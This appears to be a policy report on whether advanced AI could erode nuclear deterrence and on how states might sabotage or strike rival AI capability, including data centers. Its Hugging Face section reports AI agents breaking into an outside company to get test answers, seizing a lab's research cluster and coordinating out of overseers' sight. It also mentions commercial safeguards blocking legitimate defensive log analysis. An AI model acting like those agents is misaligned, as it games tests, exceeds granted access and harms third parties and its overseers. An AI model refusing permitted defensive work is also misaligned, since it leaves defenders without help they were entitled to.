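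The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses a weapon that could override cyberdefenses and disable command systems. Missiles that survived a first strike might then never receive an order to launch. Disabling command systems would also make missile defense more effective, since a defense that would fail against 600 warheads might stop six.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the effects of such weapons but don't explain how they would work. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its owner might obtain several such weapons in quick succession. They suggest that a sole owner could be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities, but even a weak state can destroy an enemy's cities if it has nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher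 quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

### Fearon's objections

Fearon's chapter gives several reasons to doubt that AGI, in a broad sense that includes superintelligence, would end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. Nuclear weapons matter so much because a state can use them to devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by any of them.

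Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength counted most. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Even if AGI made a country enormously rich, it could not safely conquer a rival that could still raise the risk of nuclear war.

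To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks a disarming strike is too complex to be reliable. The attacker would have to disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. In an operation with 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that every step works is only about 37 percent. A real plan would include backups to improve those odds, but the attacker would have to discover which steps needed them.

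Engineers normally discover faults by testing, and nobody can realistically test a disarming strike. An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can watch it run every day and correct its faults. A disarming strike would happen once, against forces the enemy had arranged to survive it. AGI might improve the simulations, but they would still rest on many assumptions, and Fearon points out that it would be hard to tell an improved forecast from a badly misleading one.

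Randomness also limits what any intelligence can predict. If a general chooses between several plans by flipping coins in private, an AGI cannot know the choice until the order goes out. Missiles that change course unpredictably pose the same problem for a defense, and cheap decoys make it worse.

Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. Fearon also mentions weapons hidden in the ocean or smuggled into the enemy's country in advance, and relays a suggestion that states could keep missile submarines in large lakes, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

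Fearon recommends cutting command systems off from outside networks more rigorously than states do now. Some parts have to communicate by radio, but Fearon would be surprised if there were no way to protect those links. An attacker who did disable them would gain only a temporary advantage and would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered.

Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash leaders or the officers who launch nuclear weapons, and says only that nuclear weapons might not then be among the world's five worst problems. Some of the proposed countermeasures, particularly hiding nuclear weapons abroad, would themselves be dangerous. Fearon also argues only against the possibility of a *reliable* disarming strike. AGI might still make such a strike more likely to succeed, and the threatened state would then have to build new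 forces while both sides grew more nervous. Fearon nonetheless concludes that a sudden wonder weapon is too unlikely to justify preemptive attacks.

### Geist on finding hidden weapons

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist, who also co-wrote the RAND study of conventional war. The sceptical sources are therefore less independent of one another than their number suggests. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains its central argument, that more sensors and faster computers cannot make hidden nuclear forces reliably visible.

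Geist gives two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or enemy deception, so the analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. More data cannot provide that theory, since the new data may be wrong too. The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. Each additional sensor rules some of them out but also lengthens the calculation, which is useful only if it finishes before the submarines move. Geist argues that the need for computing grows faster than anyone can supply it.

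The RAND study makes the same argument. ScienceBlog reports that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Lin notes two ways around this. The mathematics describes the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also find approximate solutions with much less work, if the simplifying assumptions are correct. Both help an army that only needs to find most of the enemy's tanks, but they help less with a disarming strike, because missing one submarine could mean losing several cities and the defender will do all it can to create the worst case.

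The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can test countermeasures on them. Countries responded to missile defenses by adding multiple warheads and decoys to their ballistic missiles, and to radar by flying bombers lower and jamming the radar. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface, but that period has ended and it is still not possible.

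Geist expects AI to be most useful for deception. According to Insight Turkey's account of his book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, it describes "fog-of-war machines" that combine false signals, fabricated images and decoys to overwhelm an enemy's analysts. Hendrycks and colleagues list such machines among the superweapons that could erode mutual assured destruction. Geist's view seems more plausible for a disarming strike, because the attacker has to know where nearly every weapon is, while the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure. But an attacker could also use such a machine to conceal its preparations.

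### Six hundred warheads

Disarming a large nuclear arsenal would be difficult even if the attack on each warhead almost always succeeded. Suppose a state has 600 warheads and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average six survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. If a missile defense then stops each survivor with probability 0.9, also independently, each of the original warheads has a 0.001 probability of arriving. The chance that none arrives is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

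| Destroyed in the first strike | Survivors stopped by the defense | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.006 | 99.4% |

In the second row, two extraordinary achievements still leave a 45 percent chance that at least one nuclear weapon gets through. How well that risk deters a leader depends on how many nuclear explosions at home the leader would accept. With the same weapons on both sides, a leader who would accept two has about a 98 percent chance of suffering no more than that.

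*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for how much a state would have to gain from disarming its rival to make a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

V is the required gain, π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a cost the attacker bears either way. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. At the 55 percent chance in the second row, the gain would have to be about 84, nearly as large as the damage from failure. At 99.4 percent, a gain of 1.6 would be enough. A leader who believed the figures in the last row might therefore be willing to strike over a fairly minor dispute.

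But those figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, when warheads on the same submarine would survive or be lost together. If the 600 warheads are on 60 launch platforms with ten on each, and the attacker destroys each platform with probability 0.99, the chance that no warheads survive rises from 0.2 to 55 percent, even without a missile defense. The average number of surviving warheads is still six, but they survive in groups of ten.

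A mistake that affects the whole attack would hurt the attacker much more than the failure of individual weapons. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that decoys have fooled the attacker's sensors and half the rival's warheads survive. If the rival launched them, a defense that stops 90 percent would still let about 30 through. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation therefore cannot exceed about 95 percent, however well each of its weapons works.

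The probability of 0.99 would be a guess, and the attacker would learn the correct figure only after starting the war. To be 95 percent confident that its weapons fail less than 1 percent of the time, it would need about 300 realistic tests in a row without a failure. It can practice against its own submarines, but they may be noisier or quieter than the enemy's and follow different routines. If the true probability were 0.95, the chance that no warhead arrived would fall from 55 to 5 percent in the second row.

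### Would these limits bind a superintelligence?

Fearon and Geist judge what is feasible partly by how people do research and build weapons, but ASI might discover kinds of sensors that no human has thought of, or make weapons so cheap that its owner could outbuild the defender. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. That could make a disarming strike realistic, and countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues similarly that nuclear weapons will eventually stop protecting a state without comparable AI.

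This is a serious problem for the argument about countermeasures, which assumes that the rival can keep up. Suppose one interceptor stops a warhead 70 percent of the time. If the cost of interceptors fell tenfold, the leader could fire ten at each warhead for the current price of one, and only about six warheads in a million would get past all ten. This again assumes that interceptors fail independently. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other nine, so the rival would want better decoys more than additional missiles.

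AI's mathematical results in 2026 support the view that the pace of human research is a poor guide to the pace of AI research. In September, about 10,000 AI agents took only 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

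A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so AI agents can try thousands of ideas and quickly learn which ones work. They could not check a plan for a disarming strike this way, because its success depends on where particular submarines are and how untried machines will behave in war. The results of 2026 therefore weaken any argument that a weapon is too difficult to invent, but they weaken Fearon's points about missing information and the lack of testing much less.

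Geist's argument from computational complexity is more open to challenge because it is mathematical. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which uses a proof produced by an Anthropic model to refute two standard assumptions about how much computing certain problems require. The practical gain was tiny. For one of the problems, the exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 1 percent of the steps for a million items, other things being equal. Both problems were also already fairly easy. A fast method for every NP-hard problem would be far more surprising because it would settle P versus NP, which was still open in December according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

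Recent results in cryptography matter more directly for nuclear command. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found, and wrote in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but a state that could break military encryption might read or forge its enemy's orders.

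Fearon's proposal for protecting radio links would survive this. It combines encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses one twice, no computer can work them out, however intelligent it is. An attacker would have to steal the tables or corrupt the people who keep them.

### The delay between inventing a weapon and fielding it

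New weapons give a country little advantage until it has enough of them in working order. Fearon points out that turning an idea into a usable weapon takes engineering, production and training, and that building factories and reorganizing an army require thousands of decisions that people disagree about. The country that gains most from AGI may therefore be the one that makes its arms industry far more efficient, and Fearon thinks this depends more on government and society than on AGI.

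The delay also gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose the United States used AI to invent a way to track submarines and needed three years to install it. If China remained about seven months behind in AI, as it has been recently, it would have AI as capable as the one behind the invention for about the last 29 months of that period, and could use it to design countermeasures. To stay ahead, the United States would have to build much faster or use automated AI research to widen its lead.

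Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead wide enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is likely. AI advances through successive levels of capability, so a DSA would require some level to be decisive even against a rival at the level just below. They add that with current cybersecurity a determined state can steal a model. The thief would still need chips to run the model and factories to build the model's designs. If superintelligence let its first owner expand both very quickly, a stolen copy might not close the gap.

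The length of the delay depends on the weapon. Tracking submarines across an ocean or defending a continent against missiles would require large amounts of equipment, some of which other countries would probably notice. Robots and automated factories could speed up the work, but they would have to be built first. A country could use a new cyberweapon almost as soon as it had one, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Cyberweapons are therefore the most likely source of a sudden advantage, although their effect on nuclear forces would probably be temporary.

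A state that sees a rival building a system to use against its nuclear forces can disperse its launchers, build decoys or add other ways to deliver its weapons instead of attacking the rival's AI. These steps carry less risk than bombing a nuclear power, but the state's leaders have to notice the system in time and believe that the countermeasures will work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share Mueller's worry about unfounded fears, which they think could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

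## How could covert sabotage and cyberattack slow a rival's AI?

A state that fears a rival's AI but does not want a war can try to slow the AI's development secretly, through the computers, suppliers and people it depends on. Such sabotage could plausibly delay a developer by weeks or months. A delay of years would be much harder to cause, because the developer can copy or repair most of what a saboteur could damage.

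Hendrycks and colleagues list most of the available methods. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds threats and violence against people, from researchers to investors. Few such attacks on AI are publicly known, so the delays in the table are rough estimates based on how quickly a developer could replace what it lost.

| Method | What the rival loses | Likely delay | Can the attacker hide it? |
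|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Its lead, but not its model | None directly | Often |
| Corrupted training, by hackers or insiders | Part or all of a training run | Days to months | Yes, if the damage is small |
| Network attack on power or cooling | Use of a data center | Hours to weeks, longer if equipment breaks | The cause perhaps, the outage no |
| Interference with chip supply | Future chips, or chips already installed | Months to years | Until the fault appears |
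| Coercion of researchers | Skills and unwritten knowledge | Months for a small team, little for a large one | Only while the victims stay silent |

### Theft of model weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has the model but loses its lead. If China stole the best American model, it would close a gap of about seven months, but it would fall behind again when the next American model came out unless its spies still had access. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a thief saves the cost of developing the model and can run it without the developer's safeguards.

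Theft and sabotage also interfere with each other. A company that discovers sabotage will tighten its security, which could shut out the attacking government's spies. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then try to make better use of it, in which case attacking American AI would be counterproductive. Theft makes little sense for a government that fears its rival will lose control of an AI, because a copy in a second country adds to the danger.

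Chinese hackers already target AI research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Google found in 2026 that they were targeting companies that develop AI, as well as government, military, healthcare and media organizations that use it.

The leading American companies may not be able to keep such hackers out. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Companies at this level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems,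 according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Better security would probably slow research somewhat, so even unsuccessful spies may delay a company's work.

### Corrupted training

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers regularly save copies of the weights. If an attacker crashes the computers, the developers return to the latest copy and lose perhaps a few hours. Corruption that nobody notices does more harm. If someone starts tampering with the data on day 10 and the developers find out on day 60, every copy from those 50 days is suspect. If they never find out, they may abandon a good method because they blame it for the poor result.

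An attacker could also make chips fail more often. If this wasted a tenth of the computing time, a 90-day training run would take 100 days. A developer whose computing capacity doubled every nine months, as the world's does, would make up the loss in about six weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. They point out that training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, which helps an attacker avoid detection. But developers use small trial runs to forecast how well a large model will perform, so a big shortfall would probably lead them to investigate. Mueller notes that, in general, attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. The attacker would also have trouble measuring its success, because it could not easily tell the effects of its sabotage from the victim's ordinary mistakes.

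### The ByteDance intern

An insider can tamper with training using access the company has granted. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused Tian Keyu, a doctoral student who was then an intern there, of tampering with the code of a model-training project in June and July. TechNode (2024) reported that, according to ByteDance, he did it because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. The company dismissed Tian in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Tian repeatedly denied the accusation.

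ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects and that some claims about the damage were exaggerated, according to BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum of $1.1 million matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. Even if ByteDance's account is entirely accurate, that amount is trivial for a company of its size. A foreign agent on a company's most important project could do much more damage, but would probably also be supervised more closely.

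Screening would not easily have kept Tian out. In December 2024, Yicai Global reported that a paper with Tian as first author had won a prestigious award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Companies compete for researchers this accomplished and can hardly turn them away as a precaution.

### Power, cooling and chips

Hackers could immediately stop all work at a data center by disrupting its cooling or power. Chips normally shut down before they overheat, so the developer might lose only hours or days, but replacing broken transformers or cooling machinery could take months. The attacker might pass off one such failure as an accident, though probably not several. Attacks on the public grid would have less effect on sites with their own generators, such as Colossus 2, and would also cut off power to homes and hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many experts believe China is already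 gaining access to its rivals' critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt services in a war.

Interference with the chip supply could have the longest-lasting effects, because chip factories take years to replace. An insider at a factory could lower the share of chips that work, which would look like an ordinary manufacturing problem. A country that designs chips could also build in a hidden way to disable them, which would threaten every chip of that type, wherever it was. But the country could probably use it only once, since buyers would know whom to blame.

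In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged risks of location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door or "kill switch", and the regulator published no evidence of one.

Some members of the US Congress had proposed that exported AI chips should report their location, to make smuggling harder, and Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend location features. A buyer would struggle to confirm that such a chip could not also be shut down remotely. Suspicion that it could gave Beijing another reason to steer Chinese companies toward less powerful domestic chips. That may slow Chinese AI for now, but it also reduces the number of chips that an American shutdown could affect.

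### Coercion of researchers

A government could use threats or blackmail to make researchers leave a project, work more slowly or commit sabotage. Mueller also lists assassination as a possible means of attack. Losing a few people would matter most to a small team with a secret method. At a large company, colleagues would know much of the work, and automated AI research would make each person less important. Anyone who received a threat might report it, so a campaign big enough to slow a leading company would be hard to hide.

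The victim's own reaction could do more damage than the threats. Many of the top AI researchers in America are of Chinese origin, and a company that began to distrust all of them would lose some of its best people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI (2026) explained that it was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and that the agents went looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent research institute, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized.

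The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers and took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, the kind of system a saboteur would want to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12. One internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a first security incident in early July did not understand its significance. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole operation came on July 19, 68 days after the first message.

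A foreign government's agents would have a harder start because they would first have to get in, whereas OpenAI's agents were already running on its computers, with a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's agents were also conspicuous at times, and caused an outage on July 4. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion and found no tampering with its public models. Still, the agents did break into a company from outside, using flaws its defenders had not known about.

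The cleanup also slowed OpenAI's research. The company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. A saboteur could cause a similar delay just by letting the victim discover the intrusion, because the victim would have to check everything the intruder might have touched.

### Does AI favor the attacker or the defender?

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reasons that if AGI greatly improves cyberattack, it should also greatly improve defense, so the net effect between equally advanced countries is unclear. The evidence so far is mixed.

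AI has made attackers faster. In July 2026, someone used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. The agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records (Lee 2026, *Dark models*). Lee also cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. In December, US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach the networks of several American agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, The Straits Times reported. China denies this.

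Defenders have gained speed too. Hugging Face used AI to spot the July intrusion and reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records looked like an attack. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's models also found more flaws in the software the agents had exploited, and OpenAI reported them to the vendor.

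Automated patching may do little to help defenders until it becomes very thorough. Suppose a company has three layers of defense with 20 flaws in each, and an attacker needs one flaw in every layer. If AI has a 90 percent chance of finding and fixing each flaw, there is an 88 percent chance that a given layer still has at least one, and a 68 percent chance that all three do. At 99 percent, these figures fall to 18 percent and 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent and that the attacker finds any that remain.

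Formal verification goes further than patching because it rules out a whole class of flaws instead of removing them one at a time. Engineers write a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that a program has a certain property, such as that no user can read another user's files. Such proofs used to take experts years even for fairly small programs, but AI's success with difficult mathematics in 2026 suggests that they will take much less work.

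A proof that software is secure covers only the properties that the engineers thought to state, and it cannot stop a bribed employee or someone with a stolen password. The agents at Hugging Face used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. If software becomes very secure, states that want to sabotage a rival's AI will probably rely more on insiders.

### Why hidden sabotage makes a poor threat

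Undetected sabotage can delay a rival's AI, but it cannot deter the rival. If a training run fails and the developers blame a bug, they will fix what they can and try again, and their government will not conclude that racing ahead is dangerous. The attacker could admit the sabotage, but the rival would then look for the way in and close it, and might retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to commit sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also see an advantage in attacks that leave few traces. A government could try to achieve both by announcing that it will sabotage dangerous projects without admitting to any particular act. But its rival would then have reason to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong.

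Suppose AI companies in a country suffer 1,000 serious setbacks, of which 50 are sabotage. Investigators recognize sabotage 80 percent of the time but mistake 10 percent of accidents for it. They will report 40 real cases and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of their reports will be correct. If leaders wrongly believe that half of all setbacks are sabotage, they will think 89 percent of those reports are correct.

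Even when sabotage is real, the victim may blame the wrong state. After the attack on Taiwan, investigators could not tell which AI model the attacker had used, and the government did not name a culprit. AI companies can sometimes help identify the attacker because they see how customers use their models. In 2025 Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to infiltrate about 30 targets worldwide (Fortune, 2025). Lee points out that hackers can avoid this scrutiny by using Chinese models, whose developers do not report such misuse. Some hackers run AI inside their victims' own cloud accounts, which also reduces outside monitoring (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*).

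Victims can also identify their attackers too late to matter in a race where leads last months. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a hacking group whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security. By Lee's account, the group had been operating since May 2018.

When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, it did not know who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI linked the break-in to agents it had been testing, and it announced this the next day. If those agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing might have found it hard to believe that an American company had done so by accident.

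## Could missiles and drones destroy a country's AI capability?

Hackers and insiders can delay a rival's AI by weeks or months. A government that wanted a longer delay might consider a kinetic attack, which means physically destroying targets with missiles, bombs, drones or explosives. In March 2026, Iran damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf with drones, providing the first evidence of how well data centers withstand kinetic attacks.

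### The strikes in the Gulf

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, "objects" struck a data center of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. Amazon later said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close to one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that, according to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the very largest.

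Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Iranian strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's updates, lists problems with rented servers, file storage, databases and the console customers use to control them. Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the strikes also disrupted banking and payments.

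Amazon kept extending its recovery forecasts, partly because the attacks continued. Iran struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain again on April 1, and the country lost a second zone that month, which made Amazon's whole Bahrain region unavailable, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The table also draws on *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company with customers in both countries.

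| Date in 2026 | Place | Amazon's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | First UAE zone | Several hours |
| March 2 | Bahrain | Many hours, then at least a day |
| March 3 | Both countries | Prolonged |
| April 30 | Both countries | Several months |
| September | Bahrain and one UAE zone | Unable to restore access |

By September Amazon had run out of ways to recover data that customers kept only in Bahrain. Most customers had moved out before the region failed, and Amazon says many now run their applications from other parts of the world. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

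Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it was targeting data centers that support the enemy's military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists further motives: punishing important American companies and the organizations that rely on them, and threatening more attacks if Iran's demands were not met. About a month after the first strikes, another damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. On July 21 it claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain, but nobody could independently verify this, according to Altawell's *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

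### How far the Gulf case applies to a great power

These data centers were easy to shut down. AP points out that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and don't protect against missiles. In Bahrain a near miss cut the power, and water used to fight the fires added to the damage. Six months later Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE, though its engineers were working under the threat of another Iranian attack.

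But the damage stayed local. The strikes affected two of Amazon's 39 regions, whereas earlier AWS software failures caused outages around the world. An AI developer might have suffered more than a bank did, because a bank can move its records to ordinary servers in Europe, while few places have 100,000 idle AI chips.

Iran also had an easier task than China or the United States would. Its targets were in small countries a short flight away, and it was already at war. Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which, according to the Modern War Institute, protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Distance is less of an obstacle for drones launched from inside the target country. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to damage bombers at their bases. A similar operation against data centers would need people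 and equipment near every site, and small drones would do less harm to a large building than to a parked aircraft full of fuel.

### How many targets would an attacker have to hit?

Those who consider large data centers indefensible point out that they are huge, cannot move, cost billions of dollars, and depend on local power, water and data lines that an enemy could attack instead of the data centers themselves. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that they are costly to conceal and that losing cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Future sites will concentrate even more computing in one place. The Modern War Institute mentions plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, while the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws less than one gigawatt.

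Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr therefore does not find the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) credible.

A rough count supports Mazarr. If the world's AI compute has doubled since the end of 2025, it now equals about 44 million H100 chips. The United States, with 72 percent, would have about 32 million. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million, so an attacker would have to destroy at least 15 sites of that size to eliminate half of American compute, and at least 26 to eliminate nine tenths. The true numbers are higher because the other sites are smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at home. To eliminate half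 of that, an attacker would have to destroy about 23 sites the size of Horinger.

Each site may have several buildings, so a few dozen sites can mean hundreds of targets. If 15 sites had eight buildings each, the attacker would have 120 buildings to hit. If air defenses stopped half of its missiles, it would need about 240 missiles to hit each building once on average. A determined enemy could destroy almost any single data center, but a large country has too many for this to end its AI program.

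China would find it harder to destroy American AI capability than the United States would to destroy China's. The United States has bases and allies close to China, while China has nothing comparable near America. China also has much less compute, so it would be hurt more if both sides lost the same amount. If the United States has seven times as much compute, China would have to destroy 86 percent of it to match what remained, even if China lost none of its own. If the ratio is 16 to one, the figure rises to 94 percent.

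### Dispersal and backup copies

Building more and smaller sites increases the number of targets an attacker would have to hit. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritize geographic dispersion. Mazarr adds concealment, hardening and spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making such resilience a national strategy.

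The UAE planned to build a five-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometers of Abu Dhabi but will now probably spread most of it across the country, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video that threatened the project and showed its undisclosed location on a map. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

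Dispersal makes it harder to train a large model. During training, thousands of chips each calculate changes to the model's weights and must repeatedly combine their results. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that engineers therefore place the chips close together, with very fast links between them. Over long distances, the chips spend more time waiting for data, so the same budget buys less useful computing.

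Suppose that training across five sites wastes a fifth of the computing time. A run that would take 90 days at one site then takes about 112. If an attacker destroys one of the five sites halfway through, the other four can finish the run about two weeks late. A developer whose only site was destroyed would have to find another before it could continue. Dispersal therefore adds about 22 days to the run, even if no attack comes, to protect against a much longer interruption. A company racing its competitors would probably not accept that delay unless its government insisted.

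Much other AI work is easy to spread out. Small experiments don't need the whole cluster, and AI agents that write code or answer customers can run in separate places. If research comes to depend more on large numbers of agents and less on single giant training runs, data centers will become less attractive targets.

Copying the weights is the cheapest way to protect a model. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on one hard drive. The losses in Bahrain show that the copies should be far apart. Availability zones protect against a fire or a power failure, but Iran damaged more than one zone in the same region. A developer should also keep distant copies of unfinished training runs, or it could lose months of computing along with the building. Every copy gives spies another chance to steal the model, so the developer has to guard them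 all.

### Air defense and underground construction

Reuters reports that the UAE's new design includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Such defenses can be worth their price. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, so spending a billion dollars to protect it would add less than 3 percent. A defense that stopped 90 percent of incoming missiles would force an attacker to fire ten times as many to do the same damage. But if the attacker fired 50, about five would get through. Two direct hits and a near miss were enough to disrupt Amazon's services in two countries. Armies also need interceptors for their bases and cities, and would struggle to supply dozens of data centers as well.

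Concrete and rock protect the computers even when interceptors fail. Emirati officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. Data centers already operate in former mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. Doing this for AI is difficult because a gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat, which has to reach the surface. Electricity also has to come in. An attacker could still stop an underground site by hitting its cooling or power equipment, but the chips, the most expensive part, would survive and could run again after repairs.

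Reuters could not establish how much the changes would add to the cost of the Emirati project or how long they would delay it. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some extra protection from air attack. Putting later sites underground is much easier than moving one that is already half built.

### How long would the setback last?

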